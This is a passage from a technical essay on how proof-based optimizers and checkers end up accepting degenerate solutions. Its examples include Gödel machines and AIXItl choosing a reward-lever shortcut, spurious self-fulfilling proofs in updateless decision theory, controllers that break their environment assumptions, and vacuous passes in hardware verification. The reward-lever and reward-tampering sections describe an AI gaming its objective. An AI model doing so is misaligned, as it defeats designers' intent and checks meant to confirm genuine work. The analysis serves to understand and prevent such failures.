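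How soon a Gödel machine finds a proof depends on the length of the technique that writes it, not the length of the proof itself. A few instructions in a loop can write a proof that checks a million cases. Schmidhuber contrasts this with the brute-force provers in Hutter's work, which go through proofs in order of size and would reach such a proof much later. It is therefore only approximately true that a Gödel machine finds the shortest proof first.

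A repetitive proof can still take a long time to compute. At a billion steps per second, the 44 processor-years of the Korean tour are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ steps, or roughly 2⁶⁰. Even if a very short program could direct that computation, it would not finish before phase 60 of universal search with K = 2, whereas the lever technique in the table finishes in phase 30.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber notes that universal search also counts the time needed to test a result, so results that take longer to check come later. If the intended solution takes longer to check than a shortcut, this delays it further.

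### A selection effect across many tasks

Degenerate solutions can make up most of a prover's successes even when most tasks have no shortcut. Suppose a prover attempts 1,000 tasks, of which 100 contain a shortcut. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Weaker prover | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts found | 80% of 100 = 80 | 95% of 100 = 95 |
| Intended solutions found in the other tasks | 5% of 900 = 45 | 60% of 900 = 540 |
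| Total successes | 125 | 635 |
| Degenerate share of successes | 64% | 15% |

One task in ten has a shortcut, but almost two-thirds of the weaker prover's successes are degenerate. The calculation leaves out tasks in which the prover misses the shortcut but finds the intended solution. Including these tasks would add about one success for the weaker prover and three for the stronger one.

The ratio of degenerate to intended solutions is

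(tasks with a shortcut / tasks without) × (success rate on shortcuts / success rate on intended solutions)

For the weaker prover, the ratio of degenerate to intended solutions is (100/900) × (80/5), or about 1.8 to 1. If the prover found intended solutions as easily as shortcuts, the second factor would be 1 and the degenerate share would drop to 10%, the same as the share of tasks with a shortcut.

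Better provers lower the share of successes that are shortcuts, even though the number of shortcuts rises from 80 to 95 in the example. The same success should therefore arouse more suspicion when it comes from a weak prover, which would rarely find the intended solution.

This effect arises whenever a prover succeeds more often on shortcuts than on intended solutions and someone then looks only at the successes, even if the search doesn't try short proofs first.

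### Three acceptance rules

An optimizer's rule for accepting a candidate determines what it has to prove. Suppose an idle program earns no reward, one that does the intended task earns 0.5 per step, and one that presses a lever earns the maximum of 1.

An optimizer that stops at the first proved optimum must prove both that a strategy earns a certain reward and that no strategy can earn more. The honest program is not optimal in this example, so the optimizer can accept only the lever or another strategy that earns the maximum. If there were no lever, it might run forever without accepting anything, even after finding a very good program, because it could not prove that nothing better exists.

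The two-level design in the forum thread *AI reflection problem* replaces its current program whenever another is provably better. Its proof searcher needs an upper bound only to stop searching. If the proof for the honest program is easier to find, the honest program runs first and the lever replaces it later.

The delay could be useful. Suppose the proof for the honest program takes an hour to find and the proof for the lever takes 1,024 times as long (ten more instructions at K = 2). The honest program would work for about six weeks before the lever replaced it. If the searcher found the lever first, the honest program would never run, because it is not an improvement on the lever.

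The Gödel machine falls between these two rules, because it has to prove that a switch beats continued search.

**Choose the highest proved value within fixed limits.** This is how AIXI(t,l) works, the computable agent by Marcus Hutter that serves as the starting program in Schmidhuber's lever example. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it in full, under the name AIXItl. In each cycle k, a candidate program proposes an action and also claims a value w_k, its estimate of the reward that it will collect from then on. To qualify, the program must have a proof that it never overrates itself:

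w_k ≤ V_k, in every cycle and after every possible history

V_k is the program's expected future reward according to a universal prior, a mixture of possible environments that gives more weight to simpler ones. Hutter's agent then works as follows:

1. It generates every string of a set length, l_P, and keeps the ones that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It discards programs longer than the limit l.
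3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. If a program does not finish in time, its claim counts as 0.
4. It carries out the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives the next input and returns to step 3.

The agent never has to prove an upper bound on what other programs could earn. Finding a proof early gives no advantage, because the agent completes the whole proof search before it acts. If rewards cannot be negative, a program that always claims 0 qualifies automatically, but any program with a justified higher claim beats it.

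Once the agent's history makes the lever predictable enough, a program that presses it can justify a claim close to the maximum, which the honest program can't match. The lever-pressing program then loses only if it or its proof exceeds the limits.

| Acceptance rule | If the lever's proof is easier to find | If the honest program's proof is easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| First proved optimum | Lever | Lever, after a longer search |
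| Proved improvement | Lever | Honest program, then lever |
| Highest proved value | Lever | Lever, if it fits within the limits |

Ease of proof still affects AIXItl, because the agent ranks programs by the reward they can justify claiming. If one program would earn 90% of the maximum reward but can justify a claim of only 30%, and another would earn 50% and can justify all of it, the agent follows the second. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this limitation, and adds that some programs never overestimate their reward but have no proof of this, or only a proof that is too long. Hutter doubts that any sophisticated program produces good actions without some form of justification, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a usable estimate of reward.

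The agent is also far too slow to build. Set-up takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle on the order of 2^l · t. With proofs of only 100 bits, set-up would need about 10³⁴ steps before the first action.

### When the effect disappears

Without a cap on reward, the prover no longer has a ready-made upper bound on what the lever can earn. Suppose the reward is a number on a counter and each press adds one. Pressing the lever may earn far more than doing the intended task, but pressing it twice as fast would earn more still, so proving a strategy optimal would require a limit on how fast anyone can press. Even without that proof, an optimizer that accepts any proved improvement would switch to the lever, and so would one that picks the strategy with the highest proved value.

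A shortcut that works only for a while falls short of the maximum reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues similarly that an agent able to tamper with its own reward signal will probably resist doing so because tampering is unlikely to help it survive, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. This argument is convincing only if tampering shortens the agent's life, and it does not in Ring and Orseau's delusion-box model.

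**The axioms may not describe the lever.** A Gödel machine can record as a theorem that it received a reward of 1 at step 57, just after pressing the lever. But that theorem covers only step 57. To prove that pressing will keep producing reward, the machine also needs an axiom that links presses to future rewards, or a probabilistic assumption that lets it generalize from its observations. Without either, it might press the lever by chance but could not prove that it should keep doing so.

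**The intended solution may be just as easy to prove.** For example, the sum of an array also satisfies the weak postcondition of `Max`. For an array of two numbers, proving that the larger number satisfies it requires checking two cases, and proving that the sum does requires one fact of arithmetic. Both proofs are trivial, so the optimizer's choice may depend on small details of the programming language or the prover's library.

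A complete specification can remove degenerate solutions. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* presents another of Hutter's algorithms, which searches for programs that provably compute a given function on every input. The programs it accepts can differ in speed but not in output, so there is no shortcut to find as long as the designers chose the right function and the proofs are sound.

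**The search may not favor short programs.** The time bound for universal search depends on P(w), which need not depend on length. If a search assigns probability 2⁻²⁰ to the technique for the intended solution and 2⁻⁶⁰ to the one for the lever, the order in the earlier example reverses, and the lever comes later by the same factor of about 10¹². Only experiments can show whether language models trained on human work search this way.

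Reusing earlier solutions can also push the search towards shortcuts. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a universal search that works through a series of tasks. On each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one. If that program used a shortcut and the next task allows a similar one, the search may find the second shortcut much sooner than the first.

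## What goes wrong when an agent acts on proofs about itself?

An agent can choose badly even when its objective contains no reward lever and every proof it uses is valid. This can happen when the agent acts on statements it has proved about its own choice, of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u". A valid proof that misleads an agent this way is usually called a spurious proof.

### Agents that reason about their own output

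The problem comes from decision theory. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent, both written as computer programs. The agent, A, returns an action. The world, U, runs A and returns the resulting utility. A can read the source code of both programs, so it can search for proofs of statements such as

A() = a → U() = u

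where the arrow means "implies". It then takes the action with the highest proved utility.

This is the core of proof-based updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats a decision as settling what the agent's algorithm returns wherever it runs, including inside a copy or a prediction of the agent. This can matter in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. Suppose the predictor runs A to make its prediction, and action 1 means taking only the second box. The code of U then implies that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and that taking both boxes yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the designers don't need a separate method for locating copies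 of the agent, because any proof about the outcome must already account for them.

The problem comes from how ordinary logic defines "implies". "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P is false, the implication holds for any Q. A deterministic agent takes only one action. If it takes action 1, then "A() = 2" is false, so "A() = 2 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000" are both vacuously true. They are also provable, because a proof can follow A's program step by step and show that it returns 1.

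Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three options, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. They apply a version of UDT to a program that always returns Low. UDT may report that Med is the program's best option, because "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable.

An agent cannot find such a proof about itself by tracing its own run, because the trace would be longer than the run. Löb's theorem gives it another way to find one.

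### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and to stronger systems:

If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P.

As the magazine Inference explains, this is surprising because everything provable from sound axioms is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P. Yet the system can prove that implication only when it can also prove P itself. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless it is inconsistent.

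The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to PA as an extra axiom. The extended system proves that P is not provable in PA.
3. If PA cannot prove P, then adding "P is false" causes no contradiction. The extended system can follow this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
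4. By Gödel's theorem, the extended system is therefore inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts the axioms of PA, which means that PA proves P.

For most statements P, it is hard to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. But if an agent acts on proofs, a proof that it will do something can cause it to do it. When P is about what the agent will do, the implication may therefore follow directly from the agent's source code.

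### The 5-and-10 example

Vladimir Slepnev's LessWrong post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) turns this into a worked example. It credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In the example, action 1 earns 5 and any other action earns 10. The agent receives a proof and checks it before acting:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

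A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a is best, return a
    otherwise, choose by some other method
```

Here "action a is best" means that, for some number u, A(Q()) = a implies U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u. Q is the program that generates the proof. Slepnev needs Q because a proof P that mentioned A(P) would have to contain itself along with other text, which would make it longer than itself.

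Let X be the statement that action 1 is best, with a value of 5:

A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q eventually finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
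2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its condition, A(Q()) ≠ 1, is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. Steps 1 to 3 used only the source code, so the formal system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
6. Q therefore does find a proof of X, and A takes action 1. It gets 5 when 10 was available.

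The checker has made no mistake, and X is true. There is also a simple proof that action 2 is best, since U's code returns 10 for action 2 and never returns more. Q never searches for that proof. Slepnev concludes that a proof searcher can be unsafe even if it returns only valid proofs, because valid proofs can make the agent choose any action.

Slepnev designed Q to mislead the agent, but an agent can also mislead itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10. With enough time, it always takes the $5, because Löb's theorem guarantees that it can prove it would get $0 if it took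 the $10.

The agent takes the $5 because its code makes it take $5 if it finds a proof and $10 by default. If the two were swapped, the same argument would lead it to take the $10. More thinking does not correct the error. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

An adversary could exploit this weakness. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an agent that acts on proofs about its own behavior will act on a spurious one, whether it found the proof itself or someone else supplied it.

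Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies Löb's theorem to programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. When two copies of it play each other, both will cooperate if their mutual cooperation is provable. Löb's theorem then implies that their mutual cooperation is provable, so both cooperate.

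### When the spurious proof is shorter

A search that tries short proofs first often avoids the trap in simple cases. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for proofs about what its actions yield, shortest first, and accepts any it finds. In the basic problem it takes the $10, because it can prove almost immediately from the world's code what each bill is worth.

That changes if the better action is harder to evaluate. Slepnev modifies the world so that it performs a long, complicated calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best gets longer because it now has to establish the result of the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it shows that the agent takes action 1, so it doesn't have to establish what happens in the other branch.

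Suppose the natural proof takes 50 lines and the spurious one takes 2,000. The search finds the natural proof first. Now add a million-step calculation that has no shortcut. The natural proof grows to more than a million lines while the spurious one stays at about 2,000, so the search finds the spurious proof first.

Slepnev points out that an innocent design choice, looking first at the actions likely to have shorter proofs, could be enough to produce a spurious proof even without a malicious searcher.

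The same flaw can produce the right choice. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 is best, and the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. Testing the agent in that world would not reveal the flaw.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

Short proofs might nevertheless be a sign of genuine consequences. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → not-ψ, then ψ is a genuine consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would be true if φ were true, even if φ is in fact false.

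Garrabrant deliberately left "genuine consequence", "much shorter" and "length of the shortest proof" without formal definitions. Participants expected the conjecture to be false, but they failed to find a good counterexample so often that they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

Slepnev's example with the long calculation does not refute the conjecture. The spurious proof leads to the conclusion that the agent takes action 1. Given that conclusion, "if the agent takes another action, it gets 10" and "if the agent takes another action, it gets at most 5" are both vacuously true. Both have fairly short proofs, so the conjecture does not favor either.

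Sam Eisenstat found an example that does refute it, and presented it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The payoffs are 10, 0 and 5:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, or 0 if it is not
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

Mathematicians generally take PA to be consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. However, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. To see why, add to PA the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0, and reason in the extended system:

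1. The agent took action 1 and did not get 0, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that A() = 1. It follows that PA proves U() = 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
5. This means that PA cannot rule out the added assumption, so the extended system is consistent.

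The extended system has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent, so PA refutes the added assumption and proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

PA cannot prove the rival statement, that action 1 yields something other than 0. This is because PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that 0 is the genuine result of taking action 1. It would also imply that taking action 1 makes arithmetic inconsistent, which is hard to accept.

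Eisenstat traces the error to step 2, where the reasoning runs backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. This is valid logic, but it is not what people normally mean when they ask what an action would lead to. In a causal model, one would change the action, leave its causes alone and follow only its effects. Eisenstat says logic has no good equivalent of this operation yet.

A missing proof is arguably a special case, because the conjecture was meant to compare proof lengths. Eisenstat therefore limits the agent's search to proofs of length n. PA can then prove both statements, but the misleading one has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. If n rises from a thousand to a million, the bound on the misleading proof's length roughly doubles, while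 the minimum length of the other proof grows a thousandfold.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding known truths to the premises. If "PA is consistent" is an axiom, the assumption A() = 1 leads to a payoff of 10 in a few steps, whereas deriving 0 requires the much longer argument through Gödel's theorem. This gives the intuitive answer in Eisenstat's example, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length to define counterfactuals in a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. This gives well-defined answers about impossible situations but doesn't show that those answers are right.

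### Limits on proof length

An agent can also avoid spurious proofs by examining every proof up to a fixed length before choosing. Suppose the limit is high enough to include the natural proof that taking $10 yields $10. If the agent also found a proof that taking $10 yields nothing, it would still take the $10, because that action has the highest utility it found. The spurious statement would then be false, so a sound system could not have proved it.

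The limit is hard to choose. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls it a "magic constant" that no one can derive from the world program alone. A longer calculation in the better branch can push the natural proof beyond any limit the designers choose.

An agent can instead set its own limit:

1. It searches until it has proved some utility for every action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
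2. It searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest utility from step 1.

Suppose step 1 produced a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. In a simple world, step 2 could also find the natural proof that action 2 yields 10. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent does not take action 2, but the agent would take action 2 if it found this. The system would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do, so the spurious proof cannot have existed.

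This agent can still fail if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. A short program can specify a calculation that long, so the limit 10^L does not cover every world. The guarantee also depends on how the world program is written, so it may fail for a different program that returns the same values.

### The diagonal step

Vladimir Nesov devised the instruction to take any action that the agent has proved it will not take. It is a diagonal argument, because the agent does the opposite of what the proof predicts, and *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) calls it the diagonal method. Others call it "playing chicken with the universe".

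Slepnev's 2011 model uses the step without any limit on proof length. It gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a statement has a proof. The agent first checks, for each action, whether the system proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action immediately. Otherwise it finds a provable utility for each action and chooses the action with the highest one.

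In the 5-and-10 problem, the system can prove from the world's code that taking $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking $10 yields nothing, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent's first step, which is to take any action the system proves it won't take, would then make it take the $10, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so the agent takes the $10 without ever having to defy a proof.

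*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines what happens without this step. For the spurious argument to work, a proof must exist and the agent must be able to prove that it will find that proof before a competing one. The agent is therefore vulnerable because it knows its own search order. The paper's agent has a halting oracle and checks possible utilities for each action in a known order, keeping the first one it can prove. Ignoring ties, it takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it checks for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it checks for the $5. For example, it takes the $5 if it first checks 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5.

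The agent is safe if it starts with the highest conceivable utility for every action. If it could prove that it would not take some action, the highest utility would be vacuously provable for that action, and the agent would choose the action it had proved it would not take. This has the same effect as the diagonal step. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for this class of agents if the designers know only the possible actions and utilities. The version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe also checks outcomes from best to worst, so it avoids spurious proofs when it reasons about itself.

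These repairs still leave several difficulties:

- No computer can implement a halting oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* restates the agent in provability logic, a formal logic of what can be proved. A program can decide every question in that logic, but only very simple worlds can be described in it.
- The agent has to block its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen notes that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the diagonal step if it could edit its own code.
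- The guarantee covers only worlds where the system can prove what each action really yields. In Eisenstat's world it cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, and an earlier version of that example showed an agent with the diagonal step also settling for 5.
- Other players can exploit the agent's ability to predict them. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that amount in dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who expects to be predicted writes 9, and the UDT agent, having predicted this, writes 1.

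Uncertainty does not remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still reason spuriously about the case where it does. Making the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it cannot predict, helps because the agent then learns what each action yields. But taking an action unpredictably can have different results from taking it as a settled policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

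### How this differs from the lever

An agent that presses a reward lever maximizes its own objective, but an agent misled by a spurious proof gets 5 when it could have had 10, which is worse by both its own objective and its designers' wishes. Rewriting the objective would not help, because it already ranks 10 above 5.

Of the three faults described earlier, this one is closest to a wrong formalization. The designers want to know what would happen if the agent took the $10, but the agent checks whether a logical implication is provable. This is harder to fix than a sorting specification that lacks a condition, where someone can add the condition. Soares and Fallenstein concluded in 2015 that no satisfactory formal account of such "what if" questions existed, and Demski and Garrabrant still treated the problem as open in 2019.

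The fault also affects far fewer systems than the lever does. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the payoff depends only on which action the agent returns, the agent could evaluate each possible policy separately instead of reasoning about its own choice. It would then get the right answers, but it could no longer recognize copies of itself by logical deduction, which is the reason for studying these agents. Ordinary program synthesis doesn't need that ability. Whether insertion sort returns an ordered list does not depend on which program the synthesizer accepts, so a proof about insertion sort cannot make itself true in this way.

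## How did trivial solutions appear in program synthesis, program repair and hardware checking?

Ordinary synthesizers and verifiers accepted trivial solutions long before anyone trained a language model against a checker. They were simpler than self-fulfilling proofs, which do not affect these tools. Many of these solutions depend on the rule that "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A controller can satisfy a specification of this form by making P false, and a hardware design can satisfy one because its designers unintentionally made P false.

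### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Reactive synthesis builds a controller that has to respond forever to inputs it does not choose. The user writes assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must keep. The synthesizer then looks for a controller that makes the following true whatever the environment does:

assumptions → guarantees

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

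Their technical example has two signals. The environment controls a request signal, r, and the controller controls a grant signal, g. The user assumes that there will be infinitely many requests, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that a grant follows every request in the next step. In temporal logic:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

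G means "always", F "eventually" and X "in the next step". The formula ¬r W g means that no request occurs until there is a grant, and none ever occurs if there is no grant.

If a controller never grants anything, the assumptions fail in every possible run. The environment breaks the first assumption if it makes no request or only one, and it breaks the second if it requests again. The whole formula is therefore true even though the controller ignores every request.

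A controller that grants at every step, requested or not, also satisfies the formula, and its proof is easier than the proof for the controller that never grants. The proof needs no cases, because g is always true and is therefore true after every request. A search that tries short proofs first could well find this controller first. It may even be an intended solution if needless grants do no harm. If they do, Bloem and colleagues suggest penalizing them.

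The implication also lets the controller do anything once the environment breaks an assumption on its own. In another of their examples, a flight control system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the formula is already true, so the system can stop serving planes altogether.

Real tools produce controllers like the one that never grants. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a small maze in which one robot has to keep visiting two corners and a second robot has to keep visiting the other two. Both must pass through the same narrow middle. The synthesizer may assume that the second robot keeps reaching its corners. They gave the problem to slugs, a standard synthesis tool. In the controller it returned, the first robot enters the middle passage and stays there forever if the second robot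 is slow to move. If the second robot gets through first, the first robot parks in the corner the second has just left. Either way, the second robot can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to keep visiting its own.

Majumdar and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that rules out blocking, and compared the sizes of the controllers. In a second set of tests, they let the other robot move two steps at a time and jump over the first robot, which made blocking impossible.

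| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm: states | New algorithm: states | Standard algorithm when blocking is impossible: states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 |

The standard algorithm blocked the other robot in all five mazes when it could. Under changed rules that prevented blocking, its controllers were between 3.5 and 61 times as large. The rule change itself may explain part of that difference, but the results are consistent with the shortcut being much simpler than the intended solution.

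The robot example does not show that the algorithm produced a blocking controller because blocking was simpler. The standard algorithm does not try small controllers first. The robot wins if it keeps reaching its own goals or if the other robot stops reaching one of its goals, and the winning condition does not rank the first outcome above the second.

### Attempts to rule out blocking

The standard algorithm works on GR(1) specifications, a restricted class for which synthesis is efficient. Bloem and colleagues explain that GR(1) tools already use a stricter form of the implication, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A safety property is one that a run can break at a definite step, such as "a grant follows in the next step".

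That stricter reading rules out the controller that never grants. The environment can make one request and wait, and the missing grant then breaks the guarantee before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But if the user asks only for a grant "eventually", the trick works again, because there is no step at which the controller has broken the guarantee. The robots' goals are also open-ended in this way, so the stricter reading did not prevent the blocking in the maze.

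*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) offers a different remedy, which is to accept an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. The assumptions in the request example fail this test because a controller that never grants can defeat them. The maze assumption fails too, although it is reasonable to expect the other robot to keep moving if nobody blocks it. Bloem and colleagues call a similar condition from earlier work "rather strong".

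Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller instead. At every point, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. A user could not express this requirement as an extra clause in the specification, because a GR(1) formula applies to one run at a time and the requirement concerns other ways the run could have continued. In the mazes with many rows, the new algorithm took about ten times as long as the standard one. It also relies on the environment being flexible. If the other robot had to return to its starting corner to recharge before going on, the new controller could still block it without detecting that it had done so.

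The problem also occurs outside mazes. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) examined 79 specifications and found that "a common problem" was letting the controller defeat the assumptions about the environment. Its tool finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) synthesized controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption, even when they could.

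### Vacuous passes in hardware checking

Hardware engineers met the same logical gap without asking a tool to design anything. They write the design themselves, and a program called a model checker examines all its possible behaviors to see whether a formula holds. A typical formula is "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

G(request → F grant)

A formula requiring every request to be granted passes trivially if no requests occur, either because a wiring mistake holds the request line at zero or because the engineer's model of the surrounding hardware never sends one. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant called this antecedent failure in 1994. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM extended the idea to other kinds of trivial pass, under the name vacuity. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalized the definition to a richer logic two years later.

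The basic test for vacuity replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and runs the model checker again. For the formula above, two replacements matter:

- Replacing "F grant" with "false" gives G(request → false), which means that there is never a request.
- Replacing "request" with "true" gives G(true → F grant), which means that grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks.

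If either of these stronger formulas also passes, the part the engineer replaced did not affect the result, and the original pass was vacuous. The method only requires extra runs of the existing software.

It would also expose the controller that never grants. Replace its guarantee with "false", and the implication from assumptions to guarantees still holds.

Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from their experience at IBM, not from a controlled study. These meaningless passes occurred even though the engineers wanted working circuits and meaningful formulas and nobody was searching for designs with easy proofs. An automatic search that kept whatever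 passed would have similar loopholes available and no engineer to notice that a result looked odd.

Later work suggests that "always" is too strong. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman proposed ranking the warnings by importance. One possible reason is that the second replacement above would flag a circuit that grants access at every step, even though an engineer may have chosen that design because it is simple and harmless. Broader definitions of vacuity probably catch more of these intentional designs along with the real mistakes.

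### Preconditions and invariants

In the cases so far, the user supplied the condition and the controller or design made it false. A tool can also have the job of finding the condition. Suppose the program is

x := x − 10

and its postcondition is x ≥ 0. The tool has to find a precondition that guarantees this result. "False" is a valid answer. No starting state satisfies it, so there is none from which the program can go wrong. The proof takes one step and works for every program and every postcondition.

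A tool that tries formulas from shortest to longest will test "true" and "false" before any formula that mentions x. "True" fails here because x could start at 3, so "false" is the first valid answer.

The precondition x ≥ 50 is also valid, but it isn't much better than "false". The user wants the weakest precondition, which admits every starting state from which the program succeeds. Replacing x with x − 10 in the postcondition x ≥ 0 gives x − 10 ≥ 0, or x ≥ 10. Asking for the weakest precondition rules out "false" and x ≥ 50 because both exclude some of those starting states.

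Requiring the weakest precondition makes the proof harder, just as requiring optimality does. To show that x ≥ 10 is a valid precondition, the tool must prove that the program succeeds from every state that satisfies it. To show that it is the weakest, the tool must also prove that the program fails from every other state. Both proofs are easy for a single assignment, but loops can make them very hard.

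With loop invariants, the trivial answer is often "true". Consider a loop that counts up to n, where n is at least 0:

```
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
```

The postcondition is i = n. A useful invariant must be true when the loop starts, stay true after each pass, and imply the postcondition when combined with the exit condition i ≥ n.

| Candidate | Holds at the start | Survives each pass | Implies i = n at the end |
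|---|---|---|---|
| true | Yes | Yes | No |
| false | No | Yes | Yes |
| i ≤ n | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool that checks only that a loop invariant holds at the start and is preserved by each iteration can return "true" for every loop. If the tool doesn't check the start, it can return "false". Requiring both checks, and also that the invariant implies the desired result when the loop ends, excludes both answers.

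If there is no postcondition, the user can ask for the strongest invariant, which describes exactly the states that the loop reaches. For this loop it is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. No algorithm can find the strongest invariant of every loop, so practical tools have to accept weaker ones.

Reactive synthesis has a problem similar to the search for a precondition. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start with a specification that no controller can meet and look for an assumption about the environment under which one can. The assumption "false" would work trivially, so they require one that is as weak as possible and restricts only the environment, which makes the search harder. Their algorithm first removes as few of the environment's moves as it can. It then adds fairness conditions, which stop the environment from avoiding certain moves forever. Finding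 the smallest set of these conditions is computationally hard, so the algorithm accepts a set from which it cannot drop any.

A tool that has to write the program can also give a trivial answer by writing one that loops forever. Many verification methods require the postcondition to hold only if the program finishes, so an endless loop meets every such postcondition. The usual remedy is to require a separate proof that the program finishes.

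### Compilers that disproved Fermat's Last Theorem

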